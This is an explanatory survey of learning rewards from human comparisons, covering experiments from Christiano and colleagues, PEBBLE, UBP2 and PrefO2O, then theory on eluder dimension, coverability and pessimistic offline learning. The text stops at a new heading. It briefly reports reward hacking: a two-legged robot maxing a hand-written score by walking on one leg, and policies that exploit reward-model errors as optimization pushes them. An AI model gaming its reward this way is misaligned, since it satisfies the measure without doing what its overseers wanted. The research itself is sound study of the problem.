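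The robot experiments covered eight simulated tasks, such as running, hopping and balancing a pole. With 700 comparisons, the agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, though their training was less stable. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agents improved substantially on most of the seven games and matched ordinary reinforcement learning on some, but never got past the first level of Qbert. Each result with human answers comes from a single run. Contractors gave the answers, except on two robot tasks, where one of the authors did.

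Christiano and colleagues also trained agents to do things for which no reward function existed, and gave the feedback themselves. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons in less than an hour, and an agent in a driving game learned to stay level with other cars from 1,300. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing cost $25, so human feedback was no longer by far the largest expense.

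### Simulated raters

Many experiments in this field use simulated raters instead of people. A simulated rater is a program that uses the true reward to pick whichever segment collected more of it. Its answers are instant and free, so researchers can do many runs, and they can also use the true reward to measure how well the agent did.

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on the same tasks with human and simulated raters. On the robot tasks, a human answer was between half as useful as a simulated one and equally useful. On most Atari games, agents trained on human answers did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer simulated answers. Inconsistency among the contractors who rated the clips may explain part of that gap, and short clips of Qbert are confusing to watch.

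On two tasks, though, people did better. Contractors comparing clips of a four-legged robot were told to prefer those in which it stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint. In the driving game Enduro, an agent exploring at random seldom overtakes another car, so the true score gives it almost nothing to learn from at first. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their feedback beat one trained on the score with the same type of algorithm. This fits Knox and colleagues' finding that people judge a segment partly by where it is heading. Simulated raters judge by summed reward, exactly as the reward model assumes, so experiments with them can't show whether a method works with people who judge differently.

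Christiano and colleagues used simulated raters to test the effect of removing parts of the method. When the raters compared single frames instead of clips, the robots needed many more comparisons to reach the same performance. Replacing comparisons with each clip's true total reward made learning much worse on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much in those tasks. It had no consistent effect on Atari. Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training gave the worst results. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally indefinitely.

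### PEBBLE

The algorithms in step 4 learn from fresh experience and then discard it, so they need an enormous amount of practice. Christiano and colleagues chose them because the reward model keeps changing, which leaves old experience with outdated rewards. Off-policy algorithms such as soft actor-critic (SAC) store experience and learn from it many times, but they learn poorly if the stored rewards are inconsistent.

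*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) addresses this problem by recalculating the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes. This is possible because the rewards come from a model that the learner can run again, rather than from the environment.

They also changed what happens before the first question. An untrained robot twitches on the spot, and two clips of twitching give a person little to choose between. PEBBLE therefore starts with 10,000 steps of unsupervised pre-training, in which the agent earns a reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited:

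r(s) = log ‖s − s⁽ᵏ⁾‖

Here s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th nearest state in its memory. By the time a person sees any clips, the robot moves in varied ways and the comparisons are more informative.

On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward, using 1,400 comparisons from a simulated rater. Lee and colleagues' version of the older method received up to 2,100 comparisons and still did worse than its counterpart trained on the true reward. PEBBLE also matched SAC on six robot-arm tasks, but needed 2,500 to 50,000 simulated answers, depending on the task. In tests on a four-legged robot, recalculating the rewards improved performance significantly, and pre-training improved it further.

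Lee and colleagues rated the behaviors themselves, spending at most an hour per task. They taught a one-legged robot to backflip with 50 comparisons and a four-legged one to wave a leg with 200. A two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward had reached the maximum score by walking on one leg, and 200 human comparisons taught it to use both. The videos are convincing, but the raters were experts and there was no numerical measure of success.

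### Methods in 2026

PEBBLE is five years old, and newer methods build on it or are compared with it. Of two methods from 2026, one saves effort by choosing practice more carefully and the other by reusing answers from earlier tasks.

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, June 2026) adds a learned model of the environment. Before each action, the agent uses the model to simulate many sequences of the next 7 or 11 steps. It scores each sequence by adding its predicted reward, the estimated value of its last state and a bonus for uncertainty. It estimates the uncertainty with ensembles for the reward, the environment and the value. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. Once it has used up its allowance of comparisons, a learned policy chooses the actions instead.

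On ten robot-arm tasks, with 500 to 10,000 comparisons from a simulated rater, UBP2's success rate averaged 76.1% over the course of training. Two methods that do not plan averaged 60.8% and 61.6%. These averages include the early, unsuccessful part of training, so they are higher for methods that learn faster and understate the final success rate. Planning by itself contributed little, since the same planner averaged only 62.6% without the uncertainty bonuses and UBP2's way of choosing questions. UBP2's average was still low on hard tasks, such as using a hammer (29.9%).

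*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses human comparisons from related tasks to train an agent on a new task, without asking people about the new one. Graduate students and staff gave 100 comparisons for each of two or three related tasks. A network turns every segment into a short vector, and the difference between two vectors represents a comparison. The program matches pairs of segments from the new task to old pairs with a similar structure and copies the old answers, giving less weight to doubtful matches. The reward model also starts from what it learned on the old tasks. Training then proceeds as in PEBBLE.

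In simulation, this method matched or beat PEBBLE-style training with simulated answers about the new task itself. Wang, Zhao and colleagues then moved the simulation-trained policies to a real robot arm, which stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and put an object into a container in 6 of 10. PEARL, an earlier method that copies answers by matching raw states and actions, succeeded in 2 of 10 and 1 of 10. The samples are small, but the gap between 13 and 3 successes out of 20 is too wide to put down to luck. The method works only if the old and new tasks have something in common, and Wang, Zhao and colleagues say it remains unclear how to handle a task whose preferences rest on something entirely new.

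The number of answers has fallen a long way on some tasks that several of these papers share:

| Task | Method | Who answered | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip, one-legged robot | Christiano and colleagues | The authors | 900 |
| Backflip, one-legged robot | PEBBLE | The authors | 50 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | PEBBLE | Simulated rater | 25,000–50,000 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | UBP2 | Simulated rater | 5,000 |
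| Sweep an object into a hole | PrefO2O | People, on three other tasks | 300 |

However, the methods in the table were not equally successful. PEBBLE matched training on the true reward in the sweeping task, while UBP2's average over training was 36.4%. The papers also use different simulators and measures.

The 2026 results also provide little evidence about learning from images. In UBP2's main experiments, the agent receives the positions of the arm and the objects as a short list of numbers. When UBP2 used camera images on two walking and running tasks, it did about as well as its own planner without bonuses on one and worse than a method without planning on the other. PrefO2O's real robot has cameras, but separate software converts their images into positions before passing them to the policy.

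### Steps without a guarantee

All of these methods work on the tasks in their papers, but none has a proof that covers the networks it uses. One weak point is how they choose which questions to ask. Asking where the reward models disagree did worse than asking at random on some of Christiano and colleagues' tasks. PEBBLE favours pairs for which the reward model's prediction is close to 50:50, which helped on the four-legged robot but made no difference on easier tasks. When Nabail and colleagues tried that rule within UBP2, average success at opening a door fell to 0.1%. Their own rule ranks pairs by the predicted probability that the first segment wins, plus the ensemble's disagreement about it. It therefore favours questions whose answers the model can already predict, which should be the least informative under the Bradley–Terry model. Switching the rule off nevertheless lowered average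 success over all ten tasks from 76.1% to 69.3%. No accepted explanation covers which rule suits which task, although theorists can prove under stronger assumptions that some ways of choosing questions are efficient.

A reward model can be wrong about behaviour unlike anything a person has judged, and training pushes the policy towards whatever the model scores highly, including its mistakes. An ensemble reveals a mistake only if its members disagree, and networks of the same design that learn from overlapping answers can all be wrong in the same way. When Nabail and colleagues made the trained UBP2 agent avoid uncertain plans instead of seeking them out, its success rate at opening a drawer fell from 77.7% to 30.8%. They suspect that the ensembles' uncertainty is a good guide to what is worth exploring but a poor guide to risk.

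Nabail and colleagues prove a regret bound for UBP2, under which the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero for sufficiently smooth problems. The proof models the reward and the environment as Gaussian processes, a class of smooth random functions with exact formulas for their uncertainty. It also assumes that the planner always finds the best plan and that the reward model's error stays within a known multiple of its estimated uncertainty. The researchers acknowledge that their neural ensembles may not satisfy these conditions. The number of comparisons does not appear in the bound, so the bound can't be used to decide how many to collect.

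The reward also changes while the policy is learning from it, whereas standard convergence proofs for reinforcement learning assume a fixed reward. PEBBLE's recalculation corrects the stored rewards, but the network that estimates Q-values was trained on the old ones and takes time to adjust. Each change in the reward model changes how the agent behaves, which changes the clips that people see and hence the next reward model. In the experiments, more answers from raters usually improve results, but none of these papers proves that the process converges for the networks they use, or that the resulting behaviour is what the raters wanted.

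## What takes the place of the number of states

A bound that grows with the number of states is too large to be useful for Atari screens or text, so theorists replace that number with other quantities. Some describe the function class from which the learner picks its estimate, and others describe which parts of the environment the agent can reach or the data cover. Most theorems about RLHF use at least one of each kind.

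### Linear features and linear models

The simplest replacement is d, the number of features. The model that Jin and colleagues assume, with both the reward and the transitions linear in the features φ(s, a), is called a linear Markov decision process:

rₕ(s, a) = θₕ · φ(s, a) and Pₕ(s′ | s, a) = ψₕ(s′) · φ(s, a)

The learner is given φ, but not the d weights in θₕ or the vectors ψₕ(s′), one for each state. It doesn't have to estimate all those vectors, because the expected value of any function V of the next state is the sum of V(s′) ψₕ(s′) · φ(s, a) over all s′, which is linear in φ(s, a) and has only d weights. The Q-function of every policy is therefore linear in the features.

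This also guarantees Bellman completeness, which means that one backward step of the Bellman equation maps any function in the class to a function in the class. Learners that compute values backwards from the last step usually need this property, because without it each step can add an error that no amount of data removes.

A table is the special case with one feature for each state-action pair, so d = SA. The aim is a much smaller d, but the assumption about transitions often prevents this. Suppose a robot in a corridor of 1,000 cells can choose to wait, which leaves it in its current cell. Waiting has 1,000 possible outcomes, one for each cell, and none is a linear combination of the others, so d must be at least 1,000. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) calls the linear assumption restrictive and cites a proof by Lee and Oh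 that d can grow with the number of states.

In a linear mixture Markov decision process, the learner instead starts with d complete models of the environment, P₁ to P_d, and the true transitions are a weighted average of them with unknown weights. For example, the robot's wheels might slip with an unknown probability p, leaving it in place. The true model is then (1 − p) times a model without slipping plus p times a model in which the robot never moves. This gives d = 2 for a corridor of any length, but the learner must be given both models.

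### Counting functions instead of states

If the learner chooses from a finite list of candidate functions, the amount of data it needs grows with the logarithm of the list's length. Suppose the true probability of each answer is 50% and a wrong candidate predicts 60%. The chance that the wrong candidate fits N answers at least as well as the truth is at most 0.995^N. About 2,300 answers are enough to reject 1,000 such candidates with 99% certainty, and about 3,600 are enough to reject a million.

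Linear functions and neural networks form infinite classes, so theorists count functions only up to a tolerance. The covering number at scale ε is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class is within ε of one of them at every input. For linear functions whose d-dimensional weight and feature vectors have length at most 1, the covering number is at most (1 + 2/ε)^d. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, its logarithm is at most about 53. The logarithm grows in proportion to d but hardly changes with ε, which is why d appears in so many bounds. For a neural network, standard estimates of the logarithm grow at least in proportion to the number of weights, so a bound that uses them is useless for a network with a billion weights and 100,000 comparisons.

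Maximum likelihood needs a slightly different count. If one model gives an observed answer a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0, their probabilities differ by only 0.001, but their log-likelihoods differ infinitely. A bracket avoids this problem by enclosing functions between a lower and an upper function that are at most ε apart. The upper function gives every answer at least as much probability as any function inside the bracket does. The bracketing number is the smallest number of brackets needed to enclose the whole class. For a single pair of trajectories whose returns differ by at most 1, the Bradley–Terry probability lies between about 0.27 and 0.73, and five brackets of width 0.1 cover that range.

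In practice the two counts are close. Li, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that changing a reward function by at most η changes every choice probability by at most 2η. A cover of the reward functions at scale 1/(4N) therefore gives brackets of width 1/N for the choice probabilities.

### How often a new input can surprise the learner

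Covering numbers are enough when somebody else chooses the data. An agent that explores has another problem, because a function that fits everything seen so far may be badly wrong about the next thing it tries. The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, limits how often this can happen. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, define it as the length of the longest sequence of inputs x₁, x₂, … for which every xᵢ comes with a function fᵢ in the class that satisfies

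|fᵢ(xᵢ) − f⋆(xᵢ)| > ε and Σⱼ (fᵢ(xⱼ) − f⋆(xⱼ))² ≤ ε², summed over all earlier inputs j < i

Here f⋆ is the true function, so fᵢ agrees well with it on all the earlier inputs but is still wrong about the new one. Strictly, the definition takes the longest such sequence for any tolerance of at least ε and any f⋆ in the class. An input can be a state-action pair or, with comparisons, a pair of trajectories.

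Optimism connects the eluder dimension to regret. An optimistic agent tries whatever looks best under the most favourable function that still fits its data. If the result is as good as that function predicted, the agent incurs no regret. Otherwise the input was surprising, and the eluder dimension limits how many such inputs there can be. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) proves that when there are finitely many inputs, the dimension never exceeds their number, so in the tabular case the number of inputs again serves as a limit.

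**Linear functions.** The function f(x) = w · x has d weights. Suppose at first that the learner tolerates no error. If fᵢ agrees with f⋆ on the earlier inputs, the difference between their weights is at right angles to those inputs. If the two functions disagree on xᵢ, then xᵢ cannot be a linear combination of the earlier inputs. At most d inputs can be linearly independent, so at most d can be surprising. With two features, for example, a learner that knows the values at (1, 0) and (0, 1) can compute the value at (0.6, 0.8) as 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second.

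Tolerating small errors adds a logarithmic factor. In one dimension, suppose that the true function is zero, that w and x are at most 1 in size, and that ε = 0.01. A first input of just over 0.01 is surprising, because w could still be 1. Each later input is surprising if its square exceeds the sum of the squares before it. The smallest squares that meet this condition roughly double each time, so up to 15 inputs can be surprising, and halving ε adds two more. Li, Foster and colleagues give a general result of d log(R/ε) up to a constant, where R bounds the length of w, and this rate is exact for linear classes.

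**Generalized linear functions.** The probability of an answer is not linear in the reward weights, because the link function bends it: f(x) = σ(w · x). Let L be the largest slope of σ and c the smallest. An error of more than ε in the probability at a new input means an error of more than ε/L in w · x. For the earlier inputs, the definition limits the sum of squared errors in probability to ε², which limits the squared errors in w · x only to ε²/c². The proof must therefore allow for about (L/c)² surprises in the same direction, where a linear class allows for about one. The bound becomes

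d · (L/c)² · log(RL/ε)

For the logistic link, L = 1/4 and c = 1/κ, so the extra factor is (κ/4)². This factor is 1.6 if returns differ by at most 1, about 1,400 if they differ by at most 5, and 30 million if they differ by at most 10.

Li, Foster and colleagues did not know whether this squared factor was necessary. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, have since proved that the dimension must grow with κ in some form. For logistic functions where w · x can be as large as B and d is larger than B, their lower bound grows exponentially in B. But the exponent is only B/4300, so the bound does not determine how large the dimension is for realistic values of B.

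Bakhtiari and colleagues also show how to avoid the problem by counting only surprises among functions already close to the truth. These functions have almost the same slope as the true function at any given input, so the slope ratio drops out and the dimension is again about d, up to logarithms. The factor κ then affects only a part of the regret that grows logarithmically with experience. The proof covers bandits and reinforcement learning with observed costs, but not yet comparisons of whole trajectories.

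**ReLU functions.** The rectified linear unit (ReLU), the basic component of many neural networks, outputs max(z, 0). Its slope is zero for every negative z, which makes the bound above infinite. The true eluder dimension is finite, but Li, Foster and colleagues prove that it is at least (R/4ε)^(d/2) even for a single unit, f(x) = max(θ · x + b, 0), where R limits the size of the weights.

Their proof uses many vectors of length 1, any two of which have an inner product of at most 1 − ε. For each such vector u, the function max(u · x − (1 − ε), 0) equals ε at u and zero at all the other vectors. If the true function is zero everywhere, a learner that has checked every vector except one still cannot rule out a value of ε at the last one, so the values at earlier vectors never determine the value at the next.

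In the plane, 19 such vectors fit around a circle when ε = 0.05. The number grows exponentially with the dimension of the space, because higher-dimensional spaces have much more room between directions. With R = 2 and ε = 0.05, the lower bound is 10^(d/2), or 10 billion for d = 20. By comparison, a linear class with 20 features has a dimension of 20 times a logarithmic factor.

Any network class that can imitate one such unit has at least the same eluder dimension, so regret bounds based on it are almost useless for neural networks. This doesn't prove that learning with networks is hard, because a learner might do better than the bound, but theorists have also proved exponential lower bounds for learning from ReLU functions. The spikes in the proof are zero everywhere except in one narrow direction, so finding one would take an exhaustive search, but most rewards that people care about are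 not like this.

A class of functions can still have a small eluder dimension when a generalized linear model would need many features to represent it. For example, each parity function picks out some of d switches and outputs 1 or −1 depending on whether an even or odd number of those switches are on. Li, Foster and colleagues show that the eluder dimension of this class is at most d, because a learner can solve for the right function as it would solve d linear equations. Writing the same class as a generalized linear model with any increasing link would take at least about 2^(d/2) features.

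### What the data cover and what the agent can reach

The other family of quantities compares how often a policy visits something with how often the data do. Let pₕ^π(s, a) be the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at step h, and let μₕ(s, a) be the same frequency in the data. The per-step concentrability is the largest value of

pₕ^π(s, a) / μₕ(s, a)

over all steps, states and actions, for one target policy or for every policy in a class. If it is 10, nothing that the target policy does is more than ten times rarer in the data. An infinite value means that the target policy does something the data never show.

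It is hard for a fixed data set to cover every policy well. Zhan and colleagues therefore use pessimism, so their guarantee only requires the data to cover one comparison policy, such as the best one.

The per-trajectory version is the ratio of the probabilities of whole trajectories, P^π(τ)/μ(τ). Suppose there is one state and two actions, the actions in the data were chosen by coin toss, and the target policy always takes the first action. The per-step ratio is 2. Over 20 steps the per-trajectory ratio is 2²⁰, or about a million, because only about one recorded episode in a million takes the first action every time.

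An agent that explores has no data set to start with, but the same ratio can still describe how hard its environment is. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, define coverability as the smallest per-step concentrability that any data distribution could achieve for all policies in a class at once. They prove that it equals

C = maxₕ Σ max_π pₕ^π(s, a), summed over all states s and actions a

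Each term is the highest probability of reaching that state and action under any policy. Suppose a card game deals one of a million hands at random, whatever the player did before, and the player then chooses between two actions. Each of the two million pairs of hand and action has a highest probability of one in a million, so the sum is 2. In a maze where the agent can steer to any of a million cells by step h, the sum is at least a million. Coverability therefore measures how many situations the agent can bring about, and situations that arise by chance add little to it.

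Large observations do not increase coverability if a few hidden states determine what happens. Xie and colleagues give the example of Atari, where the pixels depend on the internal state of the game. They prove that C is at most the number of hidden states that the agent can influence times the number of actions, even if irrelevant events appear on the screen. The number of hidden states may still be large. An Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of memory, which allows about 10³⁰⁸ settings, and nobody knows how many of these a typical game can reach.

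Coverability is also limited when the transitions are linear in d features, even if the learner does not know the features. One can then choose d policies such that the state frequencies of every other policy are a linear combination of theirs, with weights between −1 and 1. No policy can visit a state more than d times as often as the average of those d policies, so the concentrability is at most d. *Reinforcement Learning in Low-Rank MDPs with Density Features* (2023) uses this fact to build exploratory data one step at a time. If the d policies are averaged and one of A actions is then chosen uniformly at random, the coverability is at most dA.

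With returns in [0, 1] and observed rewards, Xie and colleagues prove that an optimistic algorithm needs on the order of H²C log|F|/ε² episodes, up to further logarithms, where |F| is the number of candidate value functions. If returns can reach H, rescaling them to [0, 1] divides ε by H, and the bound becomes H⁴C log|F|/ε². The agent doesn't need to know which data distribution has good coverage. In the proof, a state-action pair counts as new until the agent's past policies have visited it often enough relative to its frequency under that distribution. Because these frequencies add up to 1, visits to new pairs total at most about 2C for each step of the episode, however many states there are. For pairs that are no longer new, past data limit the average error. The result also requires Bellman completeness, and Xie and colleagues do not know whether realizability alone is enough.

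For a language model that gives one answer to each prompt, the coverability over all policies equals the number of possible answers, which is 10^2,500 for answers of 500 tokens. Coverability is useful only for a smaller class of policies. For example, it is at most 50 if no policy in the class makes any answer more than 50 times as likely as one fixed policy does.

### Neural networks on low-dimensional data

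For networks, Li, Ji and colleagues avoid the eluder dimension by studying an easier task: estimating the expected return of one given policy π from recorded data, without exploration. Algorithms that improve a policy in small steps have to solve this task repeatedly.

The data for each step h consist of K recorded transitions and N human choices. In each choice, the person picks one of three state–action pairs, with probabilities proportional to e^r. One of the three is a fixed pair whose reward is defined as zero, which removes the ambiguity about adding a constant to the reward. Because each choice depends only on single-step rewards, which lie in [0, 1], no answer is nearly certain, and κ can be absorbed into the constants.

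The algorithm first fits a ReLU network to the choices by maximum likelihood, which gives a reward estimate r̂ₕ. It then works backwards from the last step using fitted Q-evaluation, in which a second network learns to predict

r̂ₕ(s, a) + the estimated value of the next state under π

The average of the first-step estimates over the starting states is the estimate of the policy's return.

The main assumption is that the states and actions lie on a smooth surface of dimension m inside a space of much larger dimension D. A camera image of a robot arm with four joints may have 28,224 pixels, but if nothing else in the picture changes, the four joint angles determine the value of every pixel. Here m = 4 is the intrinsic dimension and D = 28,224 is the ambient dimension. Li, Ji and colleagues cite earlier research that found low intrinsic dimensions in images and in pre-trained language models.

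They also assume that one backward step from any function in the network class gives a function of smoothness α, which roughly means that it has α bounded derivatives. This is a form of Bellman completeness. The reward must depend on only mᵣ features of the state and action, and both the features and the function that combines them must have smoothness αᵣ. The networks only have to approximate these functions, and their size grows with the data so that the approximation and estimation errors shrink together.

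The theorem bounds the expected error in the estimated return, up to constants and logarithms, by

H·C₁·(K^(−α/(2α+m)) + √(D/K)) + H·(C₁ + C₂)·N^(−αᵣ/(2αᵣ+2mᵣ))

(The published theorem has the data's dimension in the last exponent, but the derivation and the text give the reward's dimension mᵣ.) The factors C₁ and C₂ measure how well the recorded transitions and the human choices cover what π does. Each is a sum over the H steps and equals H when coverage is perfect. They are milder than concentrability because they depend only on how much the averages of functions in a certain smooth class differ between the two distributions. If the data miss a tiny region in which no such function can change much, the coverage factors barely increase, whereas the concentrability is infinite.

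The dimension m in the exponent strongly affects how large K must be. The following table shows the K needed for the factor K^(−α/(2α+m)) to fall to 0.1 when α = 2.

| Dimension in the exponent | Factor | K needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (joint angles) | K^(−1/4) | 10⁴ |
| 20 | K^(−1/12) | 10¹² |
| 28,224 (pixels) | K^(−1/14,114) | 10^14,114 |

The ambient dimension appears only in √(D/K), which falls to 0.1 at about 2.8 million transitions for the robot arm's images. These numbers leave out the bound's leading factor, H·C₁, which is 400 when H = 20 and coverage is perfect. An error of 1 on a return between 0 and 20 then requires K^(−1/4) = 1/400, or about 26 billion transitions per step. The theorem therefore explains why the data a method needs could depend only weakly on the number of pixels, but it doesn't explain why real systems succeed with the data they have.

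Li, Ji and colleagues conclude that evaluation from human choices can be as efficient as evaluation with observed rewards. This requires the reward to be simpler than the environment. If αᵣ = 2 and mᵣ = 4, the same values as for the transitions, the factor for human choices is N^(−1/6), which falls to 0.1 only after a million choices. If the reward has smoothness 8 and depends on two features, about 320 choices are enough. The proof also assumes that training finds the best-fitting network, which gradient descent does not guarantee.

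### Kernels and one comparison per episode

Pavlovic and colleagues study the harder problem of an agent that explores and gets only one comparison of two whole trajectories per round. Their functions come from a kernel, a formula k(z, z′) that measures how similar two state–action pairs z and z′ are. A kernel acts like an infinite list of features whose importance gradually declines, so it can represent far more than d fixed features can. Very wide neural networks behave approximately like kernel methods under some training conditions, so the result is loosely connected to deep learning.

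A state and action together are a point in a cube with D dimensions. The reward and the transition probabilities are both linear in the kernel's infinite list of features, with weights of limited size, and the reward function is the same at every step. Rewards are between 0 and 1, so returns can reach H, and the person answers according to the Bradley–Terry model. The importance of the j-th feature must fall at least as fast as j^(−β). For the widely used Matérn kernels,

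β = 1 + 2ν/D

where ν measures how smooth the functions are. The proof also needs the kernel's basic component functions to have a common upper limit.

The difficulty shows up in the covering number. For d linear features, its logarithm barely changes with the scale ε. For a kernel class, the upper bound that Pavlovic and colleagues use for it contains a term that grows like (1/ε²)^(1/(β−1)). At ε = 0.1 this term is 100 if β = 2, but 10⁴⁰ if β = 1.05. The true covering number may be much smaller, but the learner's error margins are calculated from the bound. A finer cover therefore makes them much wider, while a coarser one introduces errors of its own. Pavlovic and colleagues balance the two by choosing the scale together with the penalties on large weights. After K rounds, the regret is at most about

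κ · max(H^2.5 · K^(1 − (β−1)²/(2β(β+1))), H³ · K^(1 − (β−1)/(2(β+1))))

The first term dominates when K is large. Its exponent on K is below 1 whenever β > 1, which holds for every Matérn kernel, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero. This is the first such guarantee for kernel models with comparisons, and the computing time is polynomial in K.

How fast the shortfall shrinks depends on D. With ν = 2.5, a common choice, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about 33 times as many rounds if D = 2 and about 4,100 times as many if D = 5. If D = 100, β is 1.05 and halving the bound takes about 10⁵¹⁸ times as many rounds. The bound on the total shortfall is then almost linear in K and has no practical value. It also contains κ, which is about 5 × 10⁸ for a 20-step problem on this scale of returns.

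Here D is the ambient dimension, so the rate in this theorem does not improve when the data lie on a low-dimensional surface, unlike the rate in the policy evaluation theorem. Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether their rate is the best possible. The methods with the best known rates for step-wise rewards divide the space into small regions. That doesn't work here because a comparison covers a whole trajectory, and the regions that trajectory passes through are random.

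### What a user could check

Some of these quantities require no data. The number of features, the kernel and the covering number follow from the learner's design, and so does the eluder dimension, although it has to be derived mathematically. The assumptions about the environment and the rater are the difficult ones.

A test can provide evidence against realizability but cannot confirm it with certainty. If a linear reward model predicts held-out answers much worse than a large network does, the true reward is probably not linear in its features. Even if both predict equally well, the linear model may be wrong about behaviour that nobody compared.

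Bellman completeness is harder to check because it concerns every function in the class. Steier (2026, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*) says completeness can rarely be checked and proposes a partial test. The test fits linear value functions to data from a random policy, then measures on held-out data how far they are from satisfying the Bellman equation. Errors that grow with the horizon suggest the features are inadequate. In RLHF the test would have to use the fitted reward, so it could reveal a problem with the transitions but not with the reward model.

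Coverage is partly measurable. For a language model, a program can calculate how likely any given answer is under the old and the new policy, so the ratio is exact for every sampled answer. Finding the largest ratio over 10^2,500 answers is infeasible, and sampling misses rare answers with huge ratios. In other environments, even the ratio for one state usually has to be estimated. Steier suggests using a cautious algorithm if the estimated concentrability is below about 30, and not trying to improve the policy if it is above 100. These limits are rules of thumb and do not follow from a theorem. Coverability is harder to measure than coverage because it involves policies that the agent has never tried.

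A user can estimate the intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring data points. Data cannot confirm that a function is smooth, because the function may have a narrow spike between the data points that does not affect its values at those points. No finite data set can therefore rule out the functions that make the eluder dimension of ReLU units so large. The rates for networks and kernels assume that such spikes are absent or limited in size.

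In *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that many bounds for reward models contain quantities nobody can calculate for a real network, such as the complexity of its function class or the best possible weights. They instead derive an error bound from the data and the learned weights. This bound still assumes realizability and known limits on how sharply the network's output can change with its weights.

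Their bound also requires the comparisons to provide information about every direction in which the weights could change. Each comparison covers only one direction, so there must be at least as many comparisons as weights. The bound would therefore not apply to the Atari reward models of Christiano and colleagues, which had 5,500 comparisons and tens of thousands of weights or more.

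## Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

The obvious way to learn from a fixed set of comparisons is to fit a reward model by maximum likelihood and choose the policy that scores highest on it. Zhu and colleagues prove that this policy can stay bad however many comparisons there are, even when the reward model is accurate on the data. Their d/ε² bound therefore requires a more cautious method.

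### An accurate reward model and a bad policy

They start with H = 1, a linear reward w⋆ · φ(s, a) and the Bradley–Terry model. Let xₙ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two answers in comparison n. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted weights ŵ satisfy

√( (1/N) Σₙ ((ŵ − w⋆) · xₙ)² ) ≤ constant · κ · √((d + log(1/δ))/N)

The left side is the error in the predicted reward difference, averaged over the recorded pairs. A pair that appears once in a thousand comparisons hardly affects this average, but it can determine which answer has the highest fitted reward.

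The counterexample has one prompt and four possible answers. Two features matter, and their true weights are −1 and 0.1.

| Answer | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1) | −0.9 | N − 1 with a₂ |
| a₂ | (1, 0) | −1 | N − 1 with a₁, one with a₃ |
| a₃ | (0, 0) | 0 | one with a₂ |
| a₄ | (0, 1) | 0.1 | none |

The best answer is a₄. Since a₁ and a₂ differ only in the second feature, comparing them gives a good estimate of the second weight and no information about the first. The estimate of the first weight depends entirely on the single comparison of a₂ with a₃. Although a₂ is worse by 1, it wins that comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, the likelihood keeps rising as the first weight grows, so only the limit on the size of the weights keeps the estimate finite. With Zhu and colleagues' limit, the estimate is about 1.36 when N is large, although the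 true value is −1. The learner then picks a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1.

The shortfall, averaged over both results of that one comparison, is about 0.27 for large N. Zhu and colleagues prove that it is at least 0.1. With 10,000 comparisons, the typical error on the recorded pairs is about 0.03, but the policy is no better. Zhu and colleagues connect this to an effect that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed in 2022, in which the true reward first rises and then falls as training pushes a policy to score higher on a reward model.

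### Choosing by the worst case

The standard remedy is pessimism, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) illustrates with a choice among several options with noisy rewards. A pessimistic learner picks the option with the highest lower confidence bound instead of the highest estimated reward, so a few lucky trials are not enough to get an option chosen.

Zhu and colleagues apply this to comparisons. Their confidence set contains all weights whose typical disagreement with ŵ over the recorded pairs is at most ρ, the right-hand side of the bound above. The learner values each policy by the least favourable weights in the set and picks the policy with the highest such value. For a linear reward there is a formula:

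pessimistic value of π = ŵ · x − ρ √(xᵀ M⁻¹ x)

Here x is the policy's average feature vector minus a fixed vector v, and M is the average of xₙxₙᵀ over the comparisons. The penalty is small if the comparisons often probe the direction x.

In the counterexample, take v to be the features of a₃. For a₂, the square root equals √N, which cancels the 1/√N in ρ. Its penalty therefore stays at about κ√d (more than 5, ignoring the constant factor), which exceeds the estimate of 1.36. For a₄, the square root is about 1, so the penalty vanishes as N grows. No comparison includes a₄, but it differs from a₃ exactly as a₁ differs from a₂, so the data still cover it. When N is too small to show that a₄ is better than a₃, the learner chooses a₃ and loses only 0.1.

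The general argument is short. With probability at least 1 − δ the true weights are in the set, and then no policy's pessimistic value exceeds its true value. Measuring all values relative to v,

value(π̂) ≥ pessimistic value(π̂) ≥ pessimistic value(π⋆) ≥ value(π⋆) − 2 · penalty(π⋆)

The second inequality holds because π̂ has the highest pessimistic value. The result depends only on the uncertainty about the best policy, so the data need not cover other policies well. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, if the square root for the best policy is at most Λ, no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than order Λ√(d/N). Their own guarantee depends on Λ, d and N in the same way.

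They simulated the counterexample with 10 to 500 comparisons, 100 times for each size. The error of the fitted weights on the recorded pairs shrank in every case, but only the pessimistic policy improved. For rewards that are not linear in the weights, they proved a similar error bound with an extra term that depends on the reward's curvature and does not shrink as N grows. They did not know how to remove this term.

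### Rankings of several answers

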